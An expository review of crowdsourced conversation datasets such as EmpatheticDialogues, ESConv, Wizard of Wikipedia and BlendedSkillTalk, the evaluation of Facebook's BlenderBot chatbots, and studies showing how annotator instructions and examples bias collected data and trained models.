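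Crowdworkers also gave higher scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. If they are equally generous to every model, Rashkin and colleagues' comparisons between models still hold, but a score of 3.25 may not mean much by itself. The experts are not necessarily right, though. In one of the other datasets, the people who had asked for support gave their own ratings, and crowdworkers came closer to these than experts did on six of nine questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this is because crowdworkers and the people who had asked for support were both generous.

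### Is the dataset itself at fault?

In *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, Debnath and Conlan (2023) criticize the data rather than the models. Some of their criticisms are more convincing than others.

They could not find seven of the labels in the emotion research that Rashkin and colleagues cite as their source: anticipating, confident, prepared, sentimental, trusting, caring and faithful. However, Welivita and Pu list "anticipating" and "trusting" among the eight basic emotions of the psychologist Robert Plutchik, whose work Rashkin and colleagues cite elsewhere in the paper. The other five are harder to defend, and being prepared or faithful is not obviously a feeling. "Faithful" remained the least used label even though the software kept offering rarely used ones.

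Debnath and Conlan also complain that nobody checked whether the stories fit their labels. In one of the printed conversations, the label is "confident" because the speaker could advise her husband on building a chicken coop. The chat soon turns to breeds of hen and noisy roosters, and the listener mostly talks about loving chickens. Still, the labels are far from arbitrary. The best emotion classifier that Rashkin and colleagues tried picked the assigned label 48% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing, and it presumably confused some near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "terrified".

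Another objection, from Debnath and Conlan, is that some listeners learned the speaker's emotion from the first sentence. Their evidence is that, of 19,306 situation descriptions, 1,015 (5%) contained the exact emotion label and 2,192 (11%) contained a word that software judged close to it in meaning. They write that both workers received the description, but according to the original paper the listener never did. Speakers often opened with something similar to the description, so the percentages may be roughly right for opening messages too, but nobody has counted those.

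This might not be a fault anyway, since people do say things like "I was proud of my brother", and a good listener should respond to them. An emotion word in the text is a more serious problem for anyone testing whether a program can infer a feeling the speaker hasn't named.

Speakers wrote longer messages than listeners, but how much longer is uncertain. Debnath and Conlan count 18.8 tokens per message for speakers and 11.6 for listeners, while Welivita and Pu count 17.88 and 13.69, so speakers wrote roughly 30% to 60% more. For sentences, Debnath and Conlan give a speaker-to-listener ratio of 1.9 in their text but 1.69 in their table. Someone with a story to tell will naturally write more, but the chatbot is meant to play the listener, so it learns from the shorter messages.

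Their most ambitious claim is that ordinary small talk, including PersonaChat, is just as empathetic as EmpatheticDialogues. They argue that there is no way to prove one dataset more empathetic than another, but if so, there is no way to prove them equal either. The ratings above suggest that the workers' replies come across as more empathetic than Reddit's, but Rashkin and colleagues did not run the same test with PersonaChat.

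### Feeling for someone and understanding them

It is hard to say how empathetic the dialogues are, partly because researchers mean different things by empathy. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. Emotional empathy is a largely automatic reaction to another person's feelings, such as becoming sad on hearing their bad news. Cognitive empathy is a deliberate effort to work out what the other person thinks and feels by taking their point of view.

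Of the 48 papers they classified, 28 gave no definition of empathy, left readers to infer one or described it vaguely. Nineteen measured only emotional empathy, with a single label or rating, and eight used several questions that covered both emotional and cognitive empathy. They argue that the field has neglected cognitive empathy as a result. They illustrate cognitive empathy with a counseling session in which a patient who is avoiding exercise says that pain scares him. The counselor replies, "It reminds you of your heart attack." Replying "That's scary" would have acknowledged the fear without showing that the counselor understood its cause.

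Welivita and Pu provide a way to check how far this criticism applies to the crowdworkers. An annotator labeled the purpose of 521 listener sentences from EmpatheticDialogues, which led to a list of 15 intents.

| Intent | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 24.4% | "What are you looking forward to?" |
| Acknowledging | 22.5% | "That sounds like double good news." |
| Agreeing | 9.6% | "That's a great feeling, I agree!" |
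| Consoling | 7.9% | "I hope he gets the help he needs." |
| Encouraging | 5.4% | "Hopefully you will catch those great deals!" |
| Sympathizing | 5.4% | "So sorry to hear that." |
| Wishing | 4.4% | "Hey congratulations to you!" |
| Suggesting | 4.0% | "Maybe you two should go to the pet store" |
| Sharing an opinion | 4.0% | "I would love to have a boy too" |
| Sharing an experience | 3.8% | "I had a friend who went through the same thing." |
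| Advising | 2.7% | "Don't take too much money with you." |
| Expressing concern | 2.3% | "I hope the surgery went successfully" |
| Expressing relief | 1.5% | "I am glad you were okay." |
| Disapproving | 1.2% | "But America is so great now!" |
| Appreciating | 1.0% | "You are very trusting." |

Almost a quarter of the sentences are questions, so listeners were at least trying to find out more. They were also more likely to answer a sad or angry message with a question than with a matching emotion, which counts against systems that try to mirror the user's mood. But many questions ask for facts, such as which trick a puppy has learned, and nothing on the list quite corresponds to the counselor's remark about the heart attack. (Disapproval is very rare, which matters for whether such training makes a chatbot too agreeable.)

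Lahnala and colleagues write that they know of no language research that tests understanding as psychologists do, by comparing an observer's guess about what a person felt with that person's own report. EmpatheticDialogues came close to allowing this test. The dataset already included the speaker's emotion, so the researchers would only have needed to ask the listener to name it after the chat.

### What happens when listeners get training

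Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, started from the view that most people are not naturally good at giving support. For their dataset, ESConv, they wrote a tutorial based on a psychologist's theory of helping skills. It taught three stages (exploring the problem, comforting the person and suggesting action) and eight categories of reply, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings and offering information. Applicants worked through eleven lessons, each with an example and a quiz, and 425 of 5,449 passed.

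The software prompted the supporter to choose a strategy before writing each message. The help-seeker rated the supporter's messages during the chat and reported how distressed they were before and after it. About three-quarters of the conversations were about a current problem.

| | EmpatheticDialogues | ESConv |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 24,850 | 1,053 |
| Preparation of listeners | Told to be empathetic | Tutorial and exam |
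| Messages per conversation | 4.3 | 29.8 |
| Average message, person with the problem or story | 18.8 tokens | 15.7 tokens |
| Average message, listener | 11.6 tokens | 20.2 tokens |
| Questions | 24.4% of listeners' sentences | 20.9% of supporters' messages |
| Suggestions or advice | 6.7% of listeners' sentences | 15.6% of supporters' messages |

Trained supporters wrote more than the people they were helping and gave more advice. Training may explain this, but so may filtering, because Liu and colleagues discarded conversations with fewer than 16 messages or with very short messages. The help-seekers' average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, but this partly reflects the filtering too, since a drop in distress was one of the criteria for keeping a conversation.

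Liu and colleagues took a small version of BlenderBot that had already trained on EmpatheticDialogues, fine-tuned it on ESConv, and asked people to chat with it before and after. People preferred the fine-tuned version's support by 73% to 20%. The original version seemed not to understand their distress and tended to talk about itself. The comparison somewhat favors ESConv because the tests ran on the same platform as the data collection. A version that chose an explicit strategy before each reply also beat one fine-tuned on the same conversations without strategy labels, but by a smaller margin, 51% to 34%.

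The supporters in ESConv were trained crowdworkers, not counselors, and 9.4% of their messages disclose something about themselves, as in "I feel the same way!" According to *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), such disclosure is common in support between peers, but professional norms discourage it. It is even stranger from a chatbot, which has no such experience to disclose.

### Empathy from newer language models

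*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024, describes how general-purpose models largely replaced specialized empathetic chatbots. Earlier systems had built-in mechanisms for recognizing emotions or using outside knowledge. Later ones adapted large language models, which were more fluent but raised new concerns about safety and reliability.

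People now often rate language models as more empathetic than human writers. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts by people looking for support. Three models from 2024 scored between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, while human writers with a background in psychology scored 3.71. Most of the models' replies also followed a template. They began by paraphrasing the post and validating the poster's feelings, then gave advice and information, sometimes with encouragement in between. The full template matched 83–90% of the models' replies in this sample and 60–83% in a second sample with newer models.

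The repetition is therefore now in the structure of the replies rather than their wording. The formula also differs from that of the crowdworkers, who asked many questions, whereas only 1% to 11% of the three models' replies contained one. The settings are not really comparable, because someone writing a single long answer to a forum post has less reason to ask questions than someone in a live chat. But without questions, a model has to rely on its first interpretation of the problem.

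Newer human-written datasets pay more attention to harmful sympathy. For *EmplifAI* (2026), a Japanese collection of medical conversations with 28 emotion labels, experienced reviewers looked for what they called "empathetic toxicity". In one of their examples, a patient is angry with an uncaring doctor, and a supporter expresses complete understanding and recommends punching the doctor. A rater who asked only whether the supporter recognized the patient's emotion might give this reply a good score.

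Human listeners may also be a poor upper limit for chatbots. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people comfort a language model that played someone in trouble. Participants' ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to how well they expressed it. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback from an AI coach between conversations. Of these, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who only practiced. Two videos lasting about a minute and a half in total had a smaller effect, with 9.0% improving. Coached participants asked more questions and gave less unsolicited advice. A language model scored the conversations, but independent human judges also tended to prefer those with higher scores. The listeners in EmpatheticDialogues,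 whose replies scored 4.19 and served as the human standard, had no such training.

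## How were separate skills blended into one chatbot?

A chatbot trained on PersonaChat talks about its character, and one trained on EmpatheticDialogues reacts to other people's feelings. Researchers at Facebook wanted a single chatbot that could do both and also discuss facts, for which they already had a dataset called Wizard of Wikipedia. In 2020 they paid crowdworkers to write BlendedSkillTalk, a dataset of conversations that combine all three skills.

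### Wizard of Wikipedia

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected 22,311 conversations for *Wizard of Wikipedia*, each between an expert, called the wizard, and a curious learner, called the apprentice. Before each of the wizard's messages, software searched Wikipedia for passages related to the conversation and showed them only to the wizard. The wizard clicked on the most useful sentence, or on an option to use none, and then wrote a reply. The researchers instructed wizards to present what they found in a fun and engaging way rather than parrot Wikipedia.

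Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset meant to teach knowledge, took its topics from PersonaChat. Annotators linked persona sentences to Wikipedia articles, matching "Ariel is my favorite princess" to *The Little Mermaid* but finding no article for "I am witty". The topics are therefore the kinds of things that PersonaChat's workers had thought to mention, such as Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

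As in the two earlier datasets, most pairs seem to have stopped as soon as they could. The software randomly set a minimum of four or five messages per person, and conversations averaged nine messages in total. The apprentices were also less curious than their role suggests. They asked a question in 13.9% of their messages and answered one from the wizard in 39.5%.

Crowdworkers then chatted with several models and rated them from 1 to 5. On topics that appeared in the training data, access to Wikipedia raised a generative model's rating from 2.11 to 2.92, but a retrieval model's rating rose only from 3.33 to 3.43, which could be due to chance. People scored 4.13. The generative model also borrowed far more of Wikipedia's wording than people did, with a word-overlap score of 30.0 compared with 11.1 for people. In a chat about showers, someone joked that the ancient Greeks were good for something,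 and the model replied that "the original showers were neither indoor structures nor man made but were common".

### How BlendedSkillTalk was collected

A chatbot with three skills still has to choose which one to use in response to a message. To get examples of people making that choice, Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Put it All Together*, collected 4,819 conversations for training and about 2,000 more for validation and testing. They told workers to be knowledgeable, be empathetic or give personal details whenever appropriate.

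Each worker in a pair received two sentences from a persona. Both workers then saw two messages taken from ConvAI2 (the competition version of PersonaChat), EmpatheticDialogues or Wizard of Wikipedia, and continued the conversation. If the messages came from Wizard of Wikipedia, the workers also saw the conversation's topic. If they came from EmpatheticDialogues, the workers saw the description of the speaker's situation, which the original listeners never saw.

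At each turn, the software showed one worker in each pair, the guided worker, three suggested replies, each from a retrieval model trained on a different dataset. The guided worker could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Smith and colleagues added them because they worried that workers would otherwise stick to one skill or write something generic.

Guided workers used a suggestion in 20.5% of their messages. Of the suggestions they used, 40% were empathetic, and this type was the most popular after all three kinds of opening. Perhaps an empathetic remark fits more situations than a fact or a personal detail.

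The software limited messages to 30 words, twice PersonaChat's limit, and blocked exact copies of persona sentences. The researchers also discarded a conversation if either worker:

- wrote fewer than three words per message;
- began with a greeting, although the conversation was already under way;
- used capital letters too often;
- repeated themselves too much;
- wrote a message that a safety classifier flagged; or
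- as the guided worker, always accepted suggestions without changing them.

The last filter still allows a good deal of copying. In the paper's sample conversation, about video games, the guided worker's first reply repeats a suggestion word for word, including the typing error "games games". Since retrieval models repeat stored sentences, a worker on Wizard of Wikipedia presumably made the error, and copying the suggestion carried it into a second dataset. Later the guided worker edited an empathetic suggestion, keeping the part about enjoying games after work and dropping "I hope it relaxes you!"

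The sample also has the same forced self-description as PersonaChat. The guided worker's persona consisted of green eyes and cat-eye glasses. Both came up in a chat about video games, though they had little to do with the topic, and the glasses were given as a reason for not playing football.

### How the opening steered the conversation

To measure how much the set-up influenced what people wrote, Smith and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of the three datasets a message came from. They applied it to messages from the unguided workers, who saw no suggestions.

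| Messages classified as | ConvAI2 opening | Wizard of Wikipedia opening | EmpatheticDialogues opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 29.6% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 49.6% | 57.5% | 30.3% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 20.8% | 17.1% | 44.2% |

Opening a conversation with two messages borrowed from a dataset shifted the style of the whole conversation. On average, 43.5% of messages matched that dataset, compared with the 33.3% expected if openings had no influence. An emotional opening had the largest effect, more than doubling the share of messages that resembled EmpatheticDialogues. A ConvAI2 opening made little difference, possibly because every worker had a persona to talk about anyway.

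Workers also tended to follow their partners. In 46.1% of cases, the unguided worker's message had the same classification as the guided worker's message just before it. Smith and colleagues again compare this with 33.3% for chance, but that baseline is probably too low here because both workers saw the same opening, which would push them toward the same style even if they ignored each other. If guided workers used each style in the same proportions as their partners, the table implies that about 38% of messages would match by coincidence. Matches would then exceed chance by about eight percentage points rather than thirteen.

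The classifier's results are better evidence of steering than of what people talked about. It assigned nearly half of the unguided workers' messages to Wizard of Wikipedia, but it may have relied partly on length, since ConvAI2's messages could not exceed 15 words. When human annotators labeled more than 700 of the conversations, only 20.5% of their labels were for knowledge, compared with 43.7% for personal background, 20.3% for empathy and 15.4% for personal situations. The annotators found at least three of these four kinds of talk in over 70% of the conversations, which confirms that the skills were blended.

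### Skill selection bias

The simplest way to build a blended chatbot is to train one model on all three single-skill datasets. Smith and colleagues found that such a model drew most of its replies from ConvAI2 and traced the problem to the format of the data.

1. Every ConvAI2 conversation comes with a persona. Wizard of Wikipedia conversations come with a topic instead, and EmpatheticDialogues conversations with neither.
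2. During training, the correct reply to any input containing a persona is therefore always a ConvAI2 reply, typically something about the speaker. The model can learn this shortcut without learning when personal talk is suitable.
3. In BlendedSkillTalk, every conversation has a persona, whatever its subject. The shortcut now favors personal talk everywhere, including conversations that call for sympathy or a fact.

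In the original training data,

$$P(\text{ConvAI2 reply} \mid \text{persona present}) = 1$$

The remedy was to add a persona and a topic to every training conversation that lacked them. The probability that a conversation with a persona came from ConvAI2 then falls to ConvAI2's share of the training data, so the model can no longer infer which skill to use just from the presence of a persona.

The researchers tried to add personas and topics that fit the existing conversations. They used existing links between persona sentences and Wikipedia topics to find a persona for each Wizard of Wikipedia topic and a topic for each ConvAI2 persona. For EmpatheticDialogues, they picked the persona that shared the most words with the first message, then a topic to match that persona.

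The chatbot was a retrieval model, so it was possible to count how many of its replies came from each dataset. These are the results on BlendedSkillTalk's test conversations, with and without further training on BlendedSkillTalk.

| Source of reply | Original data | With added personas and topics | Original data, then BlendedSkillTalk | With additions, then BlendedSkillTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
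| ConvAI2 | 64.4% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 48.1% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 11.3% | 29.4% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 24.2% | 31.6% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

Adding personas and topics cut ConvAI2's share from 64.4% to 38.9%. Without this correction, training on BlendedSkillTalk's thousands of examples of people switching between skills lowered the share only to 61.1%, which was not enough to undo the shortcut.

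After the correction, training on BlendedSkillTalk raised ConvAI2's share again, to 48.1%. This does not necessarily mean the bias returned, because an even split was never the right target. The final proportions are close to those in the human annotators' labels if empathy and personal situations both count toward EmpatheticDialogues.

This bias arose because the datasets stored different information alongside the conversations. No instruction to workers caused it, and cleaner conversations would not have removed it. The researchers used the corrected version in their later tests, so no human ratings show whether people would have noticed the difference.

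### Did blending make better conversation?

Smith and colleagues had 234 crowdworkers chat with eight models and rate them from 1 to 5. The "personal" rating is for how much the chatbot talked about itself, and the "overall" rating is for how much the worker would like a long conversation with it. Each model had at least 100 conversations, so the ratings have a margin of error of 0.2 or 0.3.

| Model | Knowledge | Empathy | Personal | Overall |
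|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 only | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia only | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| EmpatheticDialogues only | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| BlendedSkillTalk only | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Random choice among the three single-skill models | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Classifier chooses among the three single-skill models | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| One model trained on all three datasets | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
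| The same model, then BlendedSkillTalk | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

People clearly preferred most of the blended models to the single-skill ones. But a model that chose among the skills at random scored only 2.7 overall, so having the skills available was not enough. The random model did fairly well on personal talk, and the researchers suggest that talking about oneself can always work, while knowledge and empathy have to suit the context. That may make personal talk an easy default for a chatbot.

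Workers rated the Wizard of Wikipedia model 3.3 for knowledge, slightly below the EmpatheticDialogues model's 3.4. Workers could only judge how knowledgeable a chatbot seemed, and a relevant reply with no facts in it may seem more knowledgeable than an irrelevant fact.

The evidence for BlendedSkillTalk itself is weaker than the evidence for mixing skills. Adding it to a model trained on the other three datasets raised the overall rating from 3.4 to 3.6, which is within the margin of error. On conversations from BlendedSkillTalk, hits@1 rose from 80.1% to 83.8%, but a model trained on the same kind of conversation has an advantage on that measure. *BotsTalk* (2022) later used chatbots instead of people to produce a blended dataset.

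### BlenderBot

Roller and colleagues called BlenderBot's four fine-tuning datasets the "BST tasks", after BlendedSkillTalk. They built generative versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) and fine-tuned each on all four datasets together. In conversation, the chatbot received a two-sentence persona and, a third of the time, a topic, as in BlendedSkillTalk.

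Fine-tuning lowered average perplexity on the four datasets at every size.

| Version | Reddit only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million parameters | 20.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 9.4 billion parameters | 11.2 | 8.6 |

The first row is not comparable with the others because the smallest version divided text into different tokens. In the other two rows, fine-tuning mattered more than size, since the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter version predicted crowdworkers' messages better than a Reddit-only version more than three times as large. Roller and colleagues' 2020 preprint also gives separate figures for each dataset. The 2.7-billion-parameter version improved most on ConvAI2 and least on EmpatheticDialogues, where perplexity fell from 11.1 to 8.3.

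To compare versions cheaply, the researchers had each one talk to itself and asked people to choose between pairs of these conversations. Judges preferred the fine-tuned version to the Reddit-only version, 60% to 40%. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance in about 140 judgments. Roller and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have helped the model focus on personality, knowledge and empathy, or given it things to talk about.

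In the same kind of test, judges preferred the fine-tuned model with a persona to the same model without one by only 54% to 46%. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few judgments, the true benefit could be zero or fairly large. Adding a topic made no discernible difference. Presumably, the fine-tuned model had already learned much of the workers' conversational manner and did not need a persona to produce it.

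Fine-tuning looked less impressive in conversations with real people. Crowdworkers chatted with each chatbot, and judges compared these chats with conversations between employees of Google, which had built a rival chatbot called Meena. The judges found the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter version more engaging than the employees 49% of the time, and the Reddit-only version 44% of the time. The preprint had reported 36% for the Reddit-only version, which made fine-tuning look much more important. Both chatbots also benefited from a rule against short replies.

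People preferred talking to the fine-tuned version over Meena by 75% to 25%, and said it sounded more human by 65% to 35%. They also said the Reddit-only version sounded more human than Meena, by 54% to 46%.

Roller and colleagues also compared BlenderBot with the crowdworkers who wrote BlendedSkillTalk. Judges found the chatbot more engaging by 56% to 44%, though the difference was not statistically significant. They preferred the Google employees to the crowdworkers by the same margin. The chatbot was roughly as engaging as people like those who wrote its training data, but they were strangers doing a paid task, and their conversations were not an especially high standard to match.

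### What still went wrong

Roller and colleagues did not believe BlenderBot's near-tie with human conversations meant they had nearly solved the problem. The test conversations began with "Hi!", lasted about 14 messages and mostly covered what strangers ask each other. BlenderBot had trained on many conversations of this kind. It rarely made factual errors in the test, but the researchers could easily provoke them. When asked about the AI researcher Wojciech Zaremba and the Brazilian musician Amon Tobin, it invented an Italian football player and an American singer.

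BlenderBot was sometimes inconsistent. It placed Georgia in the Midwest, and it could ask what pets someone had after hearing about their dog. The researchers thought this apparent forgetfulness was often a failure of logic, because the earlier message was still in the model's input. BlenderBot also copied its partners, claiming to have a dog when they had one and to like the same bands. The researchers suggested that a more detailed persona might help, but doubted anyone could write one that covered every case.

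BlenderBot often changed the subject before a conversation became difficult. Roller and colleagues suspected that it had learned this from ConvAI2, whose speakers move quickly between topics. The training data also included Wizard of Wikipedia, which was supposed to teach it to stay on a topic, but the problem remained. They also built a version that looked things up in Wikipedia, and judges liked it slightly less than the ordinary one. It sometimes used facts unnecessarily or incorrectly, and the test conversations seldom required much knowledge.

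Their attempt to fix BlenderBot's stock phrases shows how a short test can hide a fault. They trained a version with an extra penalty for each token $c$ that would continue an overused phrase:

$$-\alpha \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

As in ordinary training, $x$ is the conversation and $y$ is the reply, while $\alpha$, set to 0.25, controls the size of the penalty. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.58 to the quantity that training minimizes, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.03. The penalty cut "Do you have" from 110 uses in 100 conversations to 60, still ten times the human count. Yet the new version was rated no more engaging against human conversations, scoring 48% compared with 49% for the old one. The judges read short conversations separately, so they had little chance to notice that the chatbot asked everyone the same thing.

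The original BlenderBot did much worse on a more demanding test. In *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), people rated only 24.8% of the original chatbot's replies as good on tasks designed for chatbots that search the internet. It was at a disadvantage because it could not search, but the result also shows how much its earlier success depended on undemanding conversation.

BlenderBot 2 (2021) tried to fix some of these problems by adding long-term memory and internet search. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* page reports that factually incorrect replies fell from 9.1% to 3.0%. But Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *There is no rose without a thorn*, found that the chatbot seldom searched in reply to a user's first message, even when it needed to. They blamed training conversations that opened with small talk, and also complained that crowdworkers had no guideline on when to search.

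BlenderBot 3 (2022) had 175 billion parameters and was still trained on all four BST tasks, among many others. Meta, Facebook's parent company, put it on a public website and used the resulting conversations to train BlenderBot 3x, partly because crowdworkers may not choose the same subjects as real users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x. A few months later, in November 2023, Meta archived ParlAI, the software behind the series, according to Facebook Research's *General Discussions* page.

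## What is the evidence that instructions themselves shape the data and the model?

So far, the evidence that instructions shaped PersonaChat and later datasets is mostly resemblance. For example, the example persona mentions a parent's job, and so do some of the personas that workers wrote. The borrowed openings in BlendedSkillTalk are better evidence, but they aren't instructions. For direct tests, we have to look at other kinds of data.

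For instructions to shape a model, they must change what crowdworkers write, and that text must change what the model does. Each step needs its own evidence. Researchers can test the first by giving similar workers different instructions and comparing what they write. They can test the second by training the same model on text with more or less of some pattern.

Two studies cover the effects of instructions on both the data and the model, though neither trained a chatbot. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, examined conversations about films and theater bookings. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined questions written to test reading and reasoning. Two more studies cover only the effects on the data. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, looked at what strangers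 talk about when nobody gives them a purpose. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, compared two versions of the instructions for one task.

Instructions are supposed to influence workers, so "instruction bias" (Hansen and Søgaard call it "guideline bias") refers only to patterns that the designers did not intend.

### A guideline full of "like"

CCPE-M is a collection of spoken conversations in which an assistant asks a user about their taste in films. A person played the machine assistant, typing questions that software read aloud. The 324-word guideline used to train these assistants used forms of the word "like" 20 times. More than half of its sentences contained a form of the word, including the instruction to ask users "what kind of movies they like".

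Assistants used "like" in their first turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of users also used it in their first reply. But "like" is the usual English verb for this subject, and no second group of assistants received a differently worded guideline for comparison. The guideline also supplied a greeting, "Hello. I'd like to discuss your movie preferences", so some of the 72% may come from assistants reading it out.

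Hansen and Søgaard therefore ran a small controlled experiment. They asked crowdworkers to imagine being asked which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and to answer. With 40 answers for each verb, people were significantly more likely to use the verb in their prompt. This is good evidence that people repeat the words in front of them, which PersonaChat's designers had also noticed. It is weaker evidence about guidelines, because these workers answered right after reading one short prompt, while an assistant has read a page of instructions some time before.

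To test the second link, the researchers trained two programs to identify what sort of preference, if any, a user's sentence expressed, such as one for a film, a genre or a person. One program was BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large amount of other text. The other was a smaller network trained only on CCPE-M. The researchers then replaced 219 uses of the verb "like" in the test sentences with other phrases. They also tested the programs on 211 sentences from Reddit discussions of films.

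These are BERT's F1 scores, out of 100. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds. For the second column, the researchers replaced about a fifth of the "like" verbs in the training data with thesaurus phrases such as "get a kick out of".

| Test sentences | Original training data | More varied training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with "like" | 79.1 | 78.7 |
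| "love" | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| "was incredibly affected by" | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Reddit sentences | 65.9 | 67.5 |

The fall from 79.1 to 73.8 that the paper's abstract reports for replacing "like" came from the oddest replacement phrase. Replacing "like" with "love" lowered BERT's score by only 0.3 points, and lowered the score of the smaller network, which was trained on no English beyond CCPE-M, by only 0.4. So the programs did not depend on the word "like" itself, but they did worse on long phrases that hardly anyone would use about a film.

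The second column is more convincing because only the wording of some training sentences had changed. BERT recovered 4.5 of the 5.3 points it had lost on the oddest phrase, even though none of the thesaurus phrases appeared in the test. Narrow wording in the training data had evidently made BERT more fragile.

It is less clear how much this matters outside the dataset. BERT scored 13.2 points lower on Reddit than on the original test, and the more varied training data recovered only 1.6 of those points. That gain amounts to three or four of the 211 sentences, which could easily be chance. A fuller replacement might have done more. But Reddit comments also differ from CCPE-M in ways unrelated to the guideline. People typed them instead of speaking, and 56% of the sentences state a preference about a film or series, compared with 30% in the original test.

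For the Reddit sentences, the thread titles served as a kind of instruction. Posters used them to ask for people's "favorite" genre or a movie they "love", and only 15 of the 211 sentences contained the verb "like".

### When workers ignored the order of the instructions

Taskmaster-1 is a collection of task-oriented conversations, some about booking film tickets. Its designers wrote two guidelines that listed the same three goals in different orders, partly to avoid this sort of bias. This let Hansen and Søgaard compare about 900 conversations in which all three goals came up.

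| What came up first | Guideline order: film, city, theater | Guideline order: theater, city, film |
|---|---|---|
| Film before city | 75% | 57% |
| Film before theater | 88% | 86% |
| City before theater | 90% | 92% |

Hansen and Søgaard conclude that the guidelines clearly influenced the conversations, but the order of the instructions mattered only where the task itself did not determine the order. It affected film and city, while the other two rows hardly change. The second guideline put the theater first, yet workers still left it until last about nine times in ten, presumably because it is hard to choose a theater before knowing the film and the city.

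If that holds generally, casual conversation should be especially easy to steer, since almost nothing about it is decided in advance. But this is a guess from one comparison, and nobody trained a model on each half of Taskmaster-1 to see whether the difference affected its output.

### Examples that workers copied

Parmar and colleagues studied the examples in crowdworkers' instructions, which workers may follow more closely than the written directions. They obtained the instructions for 14 datasets. For each dataset, they found the most common pattern of two or more words in the examples and counted how often it appeared in what the workers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of a dataset's examples and about 60% of the collected items. Five of the datasets are shown below.

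| Dataset | Pattern | Instruction examples | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, on how long events last | "How long did" and similar | 100% | 87.6% |
| ClariQ, on clarifying a request | "Are you", "Would you", "Do you" | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| DROP, on arithmetic about a text | "How many yards" and similar | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Quoref, on what a text refers to | "What is the name" and similar | 36.4% | 60.0% |
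| MultiRC, on combining several sentences | "What is", "What did" and similar | 14.3% | 41.5% |

Some of these rows are better evidence than others. Few people would ask about a name in 60% of their questions without prompting. But plenty of English questions begin with "What is" or "What did", and only one of MultiRC's seven examples began that way. Parmar and colleagues count MultiRC as a case in which workers amplified a pattern from the instructions, but it seems more likely that the workers were just asking questions in the usual way.

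The researchers respond to this objection by pointing out that datasets for similar tasks have different patterns, each resembling its own instructions. For example, QASC and HotpotQA both contain questions that require combining several facts, but "What is" dominates only QASC, where it is also the most common pattern in the instructions' examples.

They also ran an experiment in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote questions for two of the tasks, either with the original examples or without any. With examples, 68% of the questions about duration contained "how long", compared with 38% without them. For Quoref, 32% of the questions contained "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. The students also used about twice as many different patterns when they had no examples.

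The study had only ten participants, who were students rather than crowdworkers. It is still the most direct evidence for the first link, because it varied whether participants saw examples. It also gives a rough idea of how much the subject itself contributes, since more than a third of the questions about duration contained "how long" even when nobody had suggested the phrase.

For the second link, Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned models on seven of the datasets. When they trained a model only on the DROP questions that followed the pattern, it scored 75.7 on similar test questions and 31.8 on the rest. Once they added the remaining training questions, its score on the rest rose to 78.9. The model could clearly learn the other questions but needed to see some. (They may also have required different skills, such as finding a name instead of counting.)

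The results with all of the training data are more realistic, because nobody would normally throw away half of a dataset. The smaller version of a language model called T5 scored 7.1% lower on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and the larger version scored 2.6% lower. The first figure includes DROP, a dataset the researchers did not try on the larger version. On the six datasets they tried on both versions, the gaps are 9.8% and 2.6%, so size helps more than the first comparison suggests.

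The researchers conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias. But with BART, the other model they tested, the gap was 10.5% for the smaller version and 10.4% for the larger one. Two models are too few to settle the question, and the larger T5 had only 770 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots. Questions without the pattern may also be inherently harder, in which case training doesn't explain the whole gap.

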